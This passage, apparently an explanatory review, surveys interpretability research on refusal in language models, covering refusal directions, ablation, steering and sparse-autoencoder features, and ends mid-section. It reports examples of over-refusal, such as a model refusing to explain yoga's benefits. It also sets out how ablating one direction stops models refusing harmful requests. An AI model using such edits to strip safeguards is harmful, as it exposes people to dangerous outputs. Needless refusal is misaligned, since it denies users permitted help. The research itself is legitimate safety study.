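# Finding and editing the features behind refusal in language models, and the limits of suppressing one component

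## What refusal is inside a language model, and how it is edited

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to decline some requests, mainly those that would help someone do harm. They fine-tune the model on examples of suitable replies, then reward it for replies that raters prefer. A refusal is any response that declines the request, whatever its wording. The same training can also cause over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "annihilate" bed bugs because harmful requests can use the same violent verb.

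Some interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of language models, look for the parts that produce refusal and test them by weakening or strengthening them while the model runs. One motive is to reduce over-refusal. When someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, developers often respond by tightening filters, which tends to make over-refusal worse, as *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) notes. An edit that changed only the mistaken refusals would reduce over-refusal without weakening the safeguards. Other researchers want to strengthen refusal, sometimes only for chosen kinds of request. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) attempts this selective strengthening by changing the model's weights. Editing also tests how robust safety training is. If a model stops refusing dangerous requests when one small part is removed, its safety training depends on that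 part, and its developers have reason to look for a more robust design.

### The residual stream, directions and features

Today's chat assistants mostly run on transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then computes two updates to that vector. Its attention module brings in information from other tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither update replaces what was there before:

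new h = h + a + m

Here h is the vector entering the layer, a is the attention module's update, and m is the update the MLP computes from h + a. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one contribution and run the rest of the network on what remains.

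The individual numbers in the stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space would leave the model's behaviour unchanged if the matrices that read from and write to it were adjusted to match. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector r of length 1, and the dot product h·r measures how far h extends along it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of a model's activations (the vectors it computes as it runs) that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects its expression. Correlation can establish that a structure predicts a concept, but establishing the causal effect requires an edit. Many methods also assume that each feature is a direction, a straight line through the space. Barez and colleagues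 treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

A refusal direction is a direction in the residual stream along which refused and answered requests differ, and editing it changes whether the model refuses. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single such direction can control refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that even when steering with one direction works, that direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

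### Finding a component with labels

A component is any part of the model that can be edited, whether a direction, a feature, an attention head, a neuron or a layer. Supervised discovery finds components using labelled examples of the behaviour, which for refusal are usually a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones.

The simplest method is the difference in means. The researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, averages the residual-stream vectors for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting direction includes whatever differs on average between the sets, so if the harmful requests were mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, it would reflect subject matter as well as refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined the topics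 of their prompts to rule this out.

A linear classifier, or probe, learns a direction w such that h·w sorts the labelled examples as accurately as possible. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, includes both methods. A probe can be highly accurate by using information in the stream that plays no part in the decision to refuse, so its accuracy is not evidence that w has a causal role.

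Gradient search optimises the effect of the edit directly. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, start from a random direction and adjust it step by step towards several goals at once. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should stop the model refusing harmful ones. A further "retain" term penalises any change this removal causes in replies to harmless requests. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Because the direction is optimised to change refusal on the search prompts, only its effect on other prompts is informative.

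### Finding features without labels

Unsupervised discovery uses no examples of the behaviour. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) set it out in the same two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

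z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn the activation h into a much longer list z, with one number per feature. The function σ sets many of those numbers to zero, often by replacing every negative value with zero. The decoder matrix D and the offset c build ĥ, an approximate copy of h, from z. Column i of D, written d_i, is the direction that feature i contributes to ĥ, and z_i is how strongly the feature is active.

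The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the difference between the activation and its copy. If h = (5, 0, 2) and ĥ = (4.8, 0.1, 1.7), the error is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.14. Standard training minimises this squared length plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains why both terms are necessary. Without the reconstruction term, the encoder could produce features that do not preserve the activation, and without the penalty, it could use many small features on every input.

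A dictionary is learned without labels, but researchers usually use labels to choose which of its features concern refusal. There may be more than ten thousand features to choose from. Joad and colleagues rank features by how much more often they are active on harmful requests that the model refused than on harmless requests that it answered. Prakash and colleagues begin with features whose written direction is close to a refusal direction that they had found with labelled prompts.

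*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a method that only reconstructs activations cannot distinguish two features that always occur together. Barez and colleagues add that retraining the same SAE from a different random start can produce a substantially different dictionary. The lack of a clean refusal feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence about the model itself. They think SAEs are best suited to open exploration, and that supervised methods are more direct for studying a behaviour the researcher has already chosen.

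### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution while the model runs. For a direction r of length 1, the edit is:

h' = h − (h·r)r

If h = (5, 0, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), their dot product is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3, so the part of h along r is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0). Subtracting it gives h' = (3.2, −2.4, 2). The dot product of h' and r is zero, so the next layer receives nothing along r. Later layers can add a component along r again, so the effect of an ablation depends on where in the network the researcher applies it.

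The example also shows how side effects arise. If an unrelated feature lies along (1, 0, 0), the edit lowers its reading from 5 to 3.2 because its direction overlaps with r. A feature along (0, 0, 1), at a right angle to r, keeps its reading of 2. Overlap may be normal. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues describe as plausible but unproven, models store many more features than the stream has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

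Steering pushes behaviour one way by adding a direction:

h' = h + αr

The number α sets the strength of steering. With α = 2, the same vector becomes (6.2, 1.6, 2), and its reading along r rises from 3 to 5. A negative α lowers the reading. Steering adds the same amount on every input, while the amount ablation removes depends on the input's original reading along r.

Researchers can edit an SAE feature by setting its strength to zero or fixing it at a chosen value. Prakash and colleagues zero the chosen features, decode, and add back the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. This subtracts z_i d_i, the feature's strength times its decoder direction, from the activation h for each removed feature and leaves the rest unchanged. Joad and colleagues replace the original activation with the decoded vector, so their edit also removes the reconstruction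 error. Without a control run that passes the activation through the SAE with no feature removed, a change in refusal could come from losing either the features or the reconstruction error.

Zeroing a feature also differs from projecting out its direction. If a feature writes along the example's r with strength 2, zeroing it leaves (3.8, −1.6, 2), which still has a reading of 1 along r, whereas projecting out r would make that reading 0.

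### What an edit can establish

Every test of refusal sorts responses into four outcomes.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful refused (intended) | Harmful answered (a safety failure) |
| Harmless request | Harmless refused (over-refusal) | Harmless answered (intended) |

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 8 of 100 harmless ones, and after steering it refuses 99 of the harmful requests and 60 of the harmless ones. The refusal rate has risen from 0.90 to 0.99, but the over-refusal rate has also risen, from 0.08 to 0.60, so the refusal rate alone is not enough to judge whether steering improved the model.

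The rates also depend on the test set. Joad and colleagues use 50 requests from each of the four outcomes, so the unedited model scores exactly 0.5 on both rates by design. These scores therefore don't measure how often the model refuses in ordinary use.

A component is necessary for refusal if refusal falls when a researcher removes, or ablates, it. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the fraction of the behaviour that ablation eliminates. If refusals of harmful requests drop from 90 to 18, the score is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. They recommend a comparison with random components of the same size, since any damage can disturb a model. A component with a low score may still be involved in refusal, because another chain of components may have produced refusal on its own, or other components may have made up for the missing one during the same run, which is called self-repair.

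A component is sufficient for refusal if adding it makes the model refuse. Most refusal studies test this by steering the model on harmless requests. The survey by Barez and colleagues sets a stricter standard, in which the researcher replaces the activity of everything outside the component with neutral reference values and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The steering test shows that a direction can cause refusal, but it does not show whether the model normally uses that direction to refuse.

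Selectivity is the degree to which an edit changes the intended refusals and nothing else. For steering, Joad and colleagues measure it by the gap between the refusal rate and the over-refusal rate, which shrinks from 0.82 to 0.39 in the example above. That gap covers only refusal. Barez and colleagues propose a wider measure called specificity, which is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. An ablation that lowers the refusal rate by 0.72 and a factual quiz score by 0.08 would have a specificity of 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. The result depends heavily on the choice of controls, and the same edit would score the maximum of 1 if the quiz were left out.

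### How researchers score a refusal

All of these quantities depend on deciding whether a response is a refusal. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing chatbot safety, lists the usual methods. Phrase matching searches the response for stock wording such as "I cannot". A classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled responses. A judging model is a general-purpose language model that assesses the response using written instructions. It handles context better than the other methods but costs more to run.

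Phrase matching takes little compute, but it predictably misses refusals worded indirectly. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared it with human labels on 200 responses. When the phrase list flagged a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, but it missed 41 of 94 refusals, most of them indirect. Joad and colleagues ran a similar check on XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%. Both figures exclude the roughly one in nine responses on which the annotators disagreed.

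Those disputed responses are mostly deflections, in which the model neither plainly declines nor plainly helps. In reply to the bed-bug question, one model disclaimed any ability to give pest-control advice and then offered general information. WildGuard scored this as a refusal, while the annotators were divided. Written rules settle such cases, but not always in the same way:

- *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a deflection with no substance as a refusal, and labels a clarifying question about a vague, harmless request as ambiguous.
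- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) counts any response that offers a safe alternative as a refusal.
- *C-ΔΘ* combines two scorers. A trained classifier goes first and its verdict of refusal is final, so the judging model can add refusals but cannot overturn a false alarm.

Nonsense is a more serious problem because the edits themselves can cause it: a strong enough edit makes some models repeat themselves or write gibberish. A scorer that looks for stock refusal phrases counts such text as an answer, which makes the ablated component look more necessary than it is. A classifier that checks for harmful content marks the text as safe, which a careless reader could mistake for a refusal. Prakash and colleagues object to both kinds of scorer and use a classifier that tests whether the response is actually harmful. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* gives its judging model a third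 label, "unusable", for responses that fit neither category.

A single study can also use more than one scoring method. Wollschläger and colleagues test necessity by ablation, using a fine-tuned judge to score harmful answers, and test sufficiency by steering, using phrase matching to score the refusals it induces. The two sets of figures are therefore not on the same scale.

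## Experiments on directions found from labelled prompts

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction controls refusal in each of the 13 chat models they examined. The models come from five open-weight families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and range from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had taught refusal with example replies and others with preference ratings, so the result does not depend on one style of training. Most later studies of refusal directions start from the paper's method, and several dispute its conclusion.

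### The 2024 study

For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets with 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens that the chat format places after the user's instruction, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. These tokens are the same for every request and come just before the model's reply. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one at each layer and token position gave a set of candidate directions.

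They then chose among the candidates with 32 more requests of each kind. Writing out full replies for every candidate would take too long, so they used a shortcut. Each model family opens most of its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", and the total probability P of those tokens approximates the chance of a refusal. The score is the log-odds:

score = log(P / (1 − P))

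The score is zero when P is one half and positive when refusal is more likely than not. A candidate qualified if adding it raised the average score on harmless requests above zero and ablating it left the next-token probabilities on those requests almost unchanged. The researchers also excluded candidates close to the model's output, where ablation might only stop the model from writing "I". From the remaining candidates, they chose the direction whose ablation lowered the score on harmful requests the most.

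The test of necessity used 100 new harmful requests, nearly all of which the unedited models refused. Ablating the chosen direction throughout the network sharply reduced refusals. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies with a stock refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, which gives a necessity score of 1 − 0.01/0.95, or about 0.99. A safety classifier rated 97% of the replies safe before the edit and 15% after. At least 14% of the edited replies therefore contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. In one reply of this kind, the larger Llama 3 70B corrected a user who wanted proof that the Earth is flat.

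To test sufficiency, the researchers added each direction while the model answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The strength of the effect varied widely between models. In the selection stage, adding the direction gave an average score on harmless requests of 6.9 in Gemma 7B, which corresponds to a refusal probability above 99%, but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, or about 53%. Ablation, which tests necessity, worked more evenly across the 13 models. Its weakest result on harmful requests, in Qwen 72B, was −4.2, or a refusal probability of about 1.4%.

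Two further checks on Llama 3 8B tested what the ablation had removed. The edited model repeated a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to, so the edit had not merely blocked the words. When a user listed five requests and asked which ones it should reject, the model picked the same three as the unedited model, though its reasons made little sense, so it could still tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones after it had stopped acting on the distinction.

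Whether the direction was necessary for refusal also depended on the context. Many chat models run with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that comes before the conversation. In a separate test on 159 harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction and counted harmful answers. Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests without a system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default one, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. Qwen 7B did so for 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default one. Giving Qwen 7B the Llama 2 system prompt made little difference (75.5%), so the prompt's wording alone does not explain the difference between the models. Some of the replies not counted as harmful may have been deflections rather than refusals. Still, the gap suggests that Llama 2 can decline without this direction when instructed to.

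The capability checks found little damage in most models. After ablation, Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen 7B fared worst, falling from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the kinds of requests that models refuse. Asked why the government lies about UFOs, the unedited Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited model speculated about the government's motives.

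Subtracting the direction at a single layer of Llama 3 8B lowered refusal as much as ablating it throughout the network did, but it raised cross-entropy loss more on replies that the unedited model had written to harmless requests. This loss, which rises as a model predicts text less well, went from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction. Subtraction shifts activations on harmless requests by the same amount as on harmful ones, which pushes the harmless ones to values along the direction that rarely occur in the model.

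### What "mediated by a single direction" asserts

The title makes an existence claim, that each model has at least one direction whose removal stops most refusals and whose addition produces them. Both tests can succeed even if a model has more than one such direction, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a model has readings x and y along two perpendicular directions, and refuses whenever x + y exceeds 4. Harmful requests give x = y = 3, and harmless ones give x = y = 0. Ablating the x direction on a harmful request leaves a sum of 3, so the model stops refusing. Adding 5 along x to a harmless request makes the model refuse it. The x direction passes both tests, but the y direction would too, and the model uses both.

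The result counts against some designs. If the model refused whenever either reading exceeded 2, ablating x would leave y at 3 and the model would still refuse. A complete backup of this kind cannot have operated on the prompts where ablation ended refusal. The model could still have several routes to refusal, because ablation throughout the network blocks every chain of components that writes along the direction. Even ten such chains would fail together.

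Wollschläger and colleagues have since identified several directions that control refusal independently of one another, along with whole regions of directions that also control it. Joad and colleagues found directions for other kinds of refusal. The phrase "a single direction" is now best read to mean that one direction is enough in the models and on the prompts tested.

A more general argument against uniqueness comes from Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small edits, the model's output scores o change roughly in proportion to the steering vector v:

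o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o₀ is the unedited output, α is the steering strength, and the matrix J contains the rate at which each output score changes with each part of the activation. If a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent. In the invented model above, only the sum of the two readings affects the output, so adding (5, 0) has the same effect as adding (2, 3).

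Their experiments covered five traits, including formality and sentiment but not refusal, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each trait, they compared a difference-in-means vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet the trait scores they produced always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than the algebra, because two vectors that both had little effect on a trait would also produce similar scores.

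The algebra applies to steering but does not carry over directly to ablation. Ablating a direction r changes the output by about −(h·r)Jr, where h·r is the activation's component along r. Adding a vector that J maps to zero to r changes h·r, and so changes the size of the edit. Ablation therefore narrows the choice of directions more than steering does, though the example with x and y shows that more than one direction can remain.

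Neither test shows how much the model relies on the direction in ordinary use. Arditi and colleagues found some evidence in Qwen 1.8B, where a string of nonsense text that makes the model comply with harmful requests also lowered its activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length did not. This is consistent with the model normally using the direction, but the evidence covers only one string and one model.

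### Revisions to the linear picture

Ablation sets the reading along a direction to zero, which assumes that zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argued that this assumption is often false, since typical activations can lie far from zero even when the model has no reason to refuse. Their correction removes the component along r and then puts back the amount that harmless requests have on average:

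h' = h − (h·r)r + (m·r)r

Here m is the average activation on harmless requests. In the earlier worked example, plain ablation changed an activation's reading along r from 3 to 0, giving (3.2, −2.4, 2). If harmless requests average a reading of 1, the corrected edit gives (3.8, −1.6, 2) instead. This activation has a reading of 1, which is normal for a request that the model would answer.

They tested the correction on ten models. It mattered most in a version of RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Plain ablation made that model write nonsense, while the corrected edit produced coherent replies. The correction also made steering more predictable in Llama 3 8B. With plain addition, the model could answer a harmless request and refuse a harmful one at the same steering strength, because the two requests started at different levels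 along the refusal direction. The corrected edit reset that level, so the chosen strength largely determined whether the model refused, whatever the request.

Which form of the edit works better depends on the model. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared the plain and corrected edits in eight models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Plain ablation worked well on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, while the corrected version worked better on Gemma 2 9B. Ablation readily stopped the two largest models from refusing, but it was harder to make them refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 70B had shown the same asymmetry in the 2024 selection scores.

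Siu and colleagues also steered five models that editing or further training had made less likely to refuse. Moderate steering along the refusal direction cut harmful answers by 10–20% with little extra over-refusal. Stronger steering gave erratic results, and in Gemma 2 9B it produced more harmful answers than no steering. If refusal simply increased with the activation's component along this direction, stronger steering should never reduce it. They conclude that either refusal in such models is not linear, or difference in means finds the wrong direction.

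### Gradient search

Difference in means computes a direction first and tests it afterwards. The gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues builds the tests into the search, which minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = a·L_remove + b·L_add + c·L_retain

L_remove is large when the direction fails the test of necessity, L_add is large when it fails the test of sufficiency, and L_retain is large when ablating it changes the replies to harmless requests.

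Varying the weights a, b and c shows that the three aims are separate. When Wollschläger and colleagues dropped the removal aim in Llama 3 8B, they found a direction whose ablation produced harmful answers to only about 20% of test requests, compared with more than 80% when they included both the removal and addition aims. A direction can therefore be effective at causing refusal but mostly unnecessary for it. In Qwen 2.5 3B, increasing the weight on the third aim at first reduced side effects with almost no downside, but beyond a certain point the resulting directions no longer removed refusal.

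The clearest gain over difference in means was on TruthfulQA. The table lists each model's score without an edit and after ablating a direction found by each method.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
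| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Directions found by gradient search avoided 40% of the loss on average, from about 10% in Qwen 2.5 3B to about 60% in Qwen 2.5 14B. They reduced refusal about as much as the difference-in-means directions did. After ablation, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers at a rate of 79.1 out of 100 with the difference-in-means direction and 76.8 with the gradient-search direction. In Llama 3 8B, the rates were 79.7 and 80.3, respectively.

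Arditi and colleagues attributed the TruthfulQA losses to the questions' closeness to refusal. If that were the only cause, any edit that removed refusal equally well should lower the score by about the same amount. In these results, a different direction lowers it less, so part of the loss must come from other information that the difference-in-means direction carries. The remaining loss could be an unavoidable effect of removing refusal, or a flaw that a better search would fix.

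Results on other benchmarks were less one-sided. In Llama 3 8B, the difference-in-means direction lowered the MMLU score from 58.1 to 55.5, while the gradient-search direction gave 58.2. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the gradient-search direction lowered the score more, from 30.5 to 29.3, compared with 30.3 for difference in means. Wollschläger and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 2B towards refusal at a range of strengths. At any level of over-refusal, the gradient-search direction made the model refuse at least as many harmful requests as the difference-in-means direction did.

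The search method depends partly on the difference-in-means method. The search needs examples of the replies it should produce, and Wollschläger and colleagues generated them by editing the model with the difference-in-means direction. They list the shared targets as a limitation, because a search that always uses the same target replies may miss mechanisms that would produce different ones.

### How selection shapes the result

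A difference-in-means study reports one direction from a large pool of candidates. With five token positions, as in the study by Siu and colleagues, a 32-layer model yields 160 candidates, few of them usable. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied the original 2024 selection rules to Qwen 2.5 7B, only one candidate could induce refusal while keeping its side effects within the limit. They report that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidates had side effects too large to use. *From Latents to Wires* (2026), which uses difference in means as a baseline for another editing method, kept the original rules and found five eligible candidates in a Qwen model and three in a GLM model. In the comparison by Siu and colleagues, the original procedure found no direction for Gemma 2 27B.

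Arditi and colleagues tested the selected direction on requests that had played no part in choosing it, so a lucky fit to the selection prompts cannot explain the fall from 0.95 to 0.01. Selection still limits what can be concluded, because a typical harmful-minus-harmless difference does not control refusal cleanly, and the success of the best one does not show that refusal is easy to isolate. The selection rules also excluded any candidate that failed to induce refusal or that disturbed harmless replies, so any direction they reported would have shown some sufficiency and some selectivity. Arditi and colleagues call the paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract such a direction.

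Random directions are the usual control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies abstention, which covers declining for safety and declining because a question is ambiguous or beyond the model's knowledge. The paper steered Qwen3-4B with random directions of the same length as the abstention direction and found no clear systematic change in how often the model abstained, though it ran this control only once. The result rules out the idea that any push of that size would change how often the model abstains. The control does not correct for selection, which would require putting an equally large pool of random directions through the same selection rules and reporting the best one.

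The scoring shortcut can also distort selection. Siu and colleagues object that "I" also begins helpful replies such as "I can do that", and that a model with unusual refusals needs its own list of opening tokens. Their method, COSMIC, scores candidate directions using the model's activations instead of its output text. It adds each candidate while the model processes harmless requests and measures how closely the resulting activations resemble those of harmful requests. It then ablates the candidate on harmful requests and measures how closely the activations resemble those of harmless ones. COSMIC selects the candidate with the highest combined similarity, after checking for side effects. Its directions performed about as well as those from the original procedure, which suggests that the 2024 findings did not depend on the choice of refusal words.

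### What the labels pick out

COSMIC still relies on the labels "harmful" and "harmless", as does every direction described so far. Arditi and colleagues made these labels coincide with refusal by removing harmful requests that the model seemed likely to answer, and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse, from their selection and test sets. This left only harmful requests that it seemed likely to refuse and harmless ones that it seemed likely to answer. A direction that separates these two groups might represent the decision to refuse, the harmfulness of the request, or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the name "refusal direction" to describe the direction's effect.

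Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added back the two missing groups, harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered still grouped with the other harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing markers, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

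Steering a harmless request along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse it. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the permitted answers. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

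A reader of a forum post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing it. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may act superficially, by prompting words that carry a sense of refusal. This weakens the test as evidence about refusal, but the contrast between the two directions remains.

In their 2024 study, Arditi and colleagues averaged activations after the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates, so the resulting directions probably reflect refusal more than the labels alone would suggest. But Arditi and colleagues also measured the same directions in four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. Harmful requests already had high readings and harmless ones had low readings. Since base models do not refuse, the directions must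 have represented something closer to harmfulness at that stage, and safety training seems to have repurposed them.

Siu and colleagues separated the labels from behaviour in another way, by using a system prompt to make models refuse everything. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests with that prompt in place, then tested the resulting direction without it. Because the models had refused both sets, visible refusal could not have produced the difference. Ablating the direction in Llama 3.1 70B still yielded harmful answers to 78% of harmful requests, against 83% for a direction computed from ordinary prompts. In Qwen 2.5 72B the figures were 17% and 89%, so the same method picks out different things in different models. Siu and colleagues take the successes as a sign that a refusal signal persists inside the model even when the output doesn't show it. The Llama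 result would also occur if the direction represented harmfulness and the model based its refusals on that.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a difference in means can also pick up the topics of the questions and how current they are. It studied cases in which Qwen3-1.7B declines because it does not know the answer. A trained probe mainly picked up the words that open a refusal. The study did not check whether its direction matches the one for safety refusals, so it does not prove that the 2024 directions have the same weakness.

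One remedy is to label prompts by what the model did. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studies models that write out their reasoning before they reply, and subtracts the average activation on prompts the model answered from the average on prompts it refused. It computes this difference once at the end of the prompt and once over the reasoning. Labelling by behaviour brings the direction closer to refusal. But refused prompts are usually more harmful than answered ones, so the difference will still reflect both refusal and harmfulness unless the researcher also matches the two groups for harmfulness.

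## Experiments on features found by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their features without labels, but researchers nearly always use labels to choose which features concern refusal. That choice can still mix refusal with harmfulness and topic, a problem that also affects directions found from labelled prompts.

### Why choosing features takes labels

SAEs are not trained specifically to find refusal features. The SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* were trained on model activations from educational web pages. Those for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, have about 16,000 or 65,000 features, none of them marked as relevant to refusal.

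Many refusal studies also use SAEs trained on a base model, which has had no refusal training. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in Gemma 2 2B. They trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, then reconstructed a refusal direction with both the original and the chat-trained SAEs. The reconstruction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was 0.86 with the original SAEs and 0.98 with the chat-trained ones, so the base-model SAEs captured most of the direction.

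Written descriptions of features could in principle replace labels, but searching them can miss features linked to refusal. A language model writes each description by reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly and summarising what those passages have in common. Among the features that Yeo and colleagues linked to refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, one is described as "references to advertising and promotional content" and another as "phrases related to safety and expertise in produce use". A search for the word "refusal" would find neither, so Yeo and colleagues tested a feature's effect before reading its description.

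### Rules for selecting refusal features

The feature-selection rule that needs the least data uses a single refusal. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* takes one harmful request with a one-sentence refusal and ranks the features active on the refusal by how many of its tokens they are active on and how strongly. This method comes from an earlier study that steered Phi-3 Mini. Features chosen this way could steer Qwen3 models towards refusal. However, the rule does not compare the refusal with other text, so a feature for polite first-person sentences could rank as highly as one specific to refusal.

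Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, a method for making models refuse more reliably, added the comparison. They averaged each feature's activity over 16 scripted refusals, then subtracted the larger of two other averages:

score = refusal average − max(neutral average, harmful average)

The neutral average comes from ordinary answers, and the harmful average comes from the unedited model's replies to harmful requests. A politeness feature that averages 6 on refusals, 5 on neutral answers and 2 on harmful ones would score 1. A feature with averages of 3, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 2.8 and rank higher, although it is less active on refusals.

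Other rules compare prompts instead of replies, either by how often a feature is active, as Joad and colleagues do, or by how strongly it is active on average. Like the difference in means, these rules can capture the topic of the prompts as well as refusal.

Prakash and colleagues select features by their alignment with a refusal direction, so all the information about refusal used in the selection comes from the labels used to find that direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used the same rule in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* and did not claim that the SAE had discovered a new safety concept. Yeo and colleagues used it as a first filter and note that the features can only be as good as the direction.

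The last group of rules estimates what an edit to the feature would do. Attribution, the usual method, multiplies the planned change in a feature's strength by the sensitivity of the output to that feature:

effect ≈ (z' − z) × ∂m/∂z

Here z is the feature's strength, z' is its strength after the edit, and m is a measure of the output. If m is the probability of a refusal token, z is 4, the edit sets it to 0, and the sensitivity is 0.05, the predicted change is 0.05 × (0 − 4) = −0.2. One backward pass, which is the same calculation that training uses, gives the sensitivity for every feature at once. Testing each feature with its own edit would take thousands of runs.

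### Separate features for harm and refusal

Yeo and colleagues compared four of these rules in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each harmful request, they used a rule to select a small set of features and multiplied the strengths of those features by a negative number. They used a classifier to count harmful answers to 100 requests from each of three safety test sets. They compared the results with those from the difference-in-means direction, which they treated as an upper limit on what a set of features could achieve.

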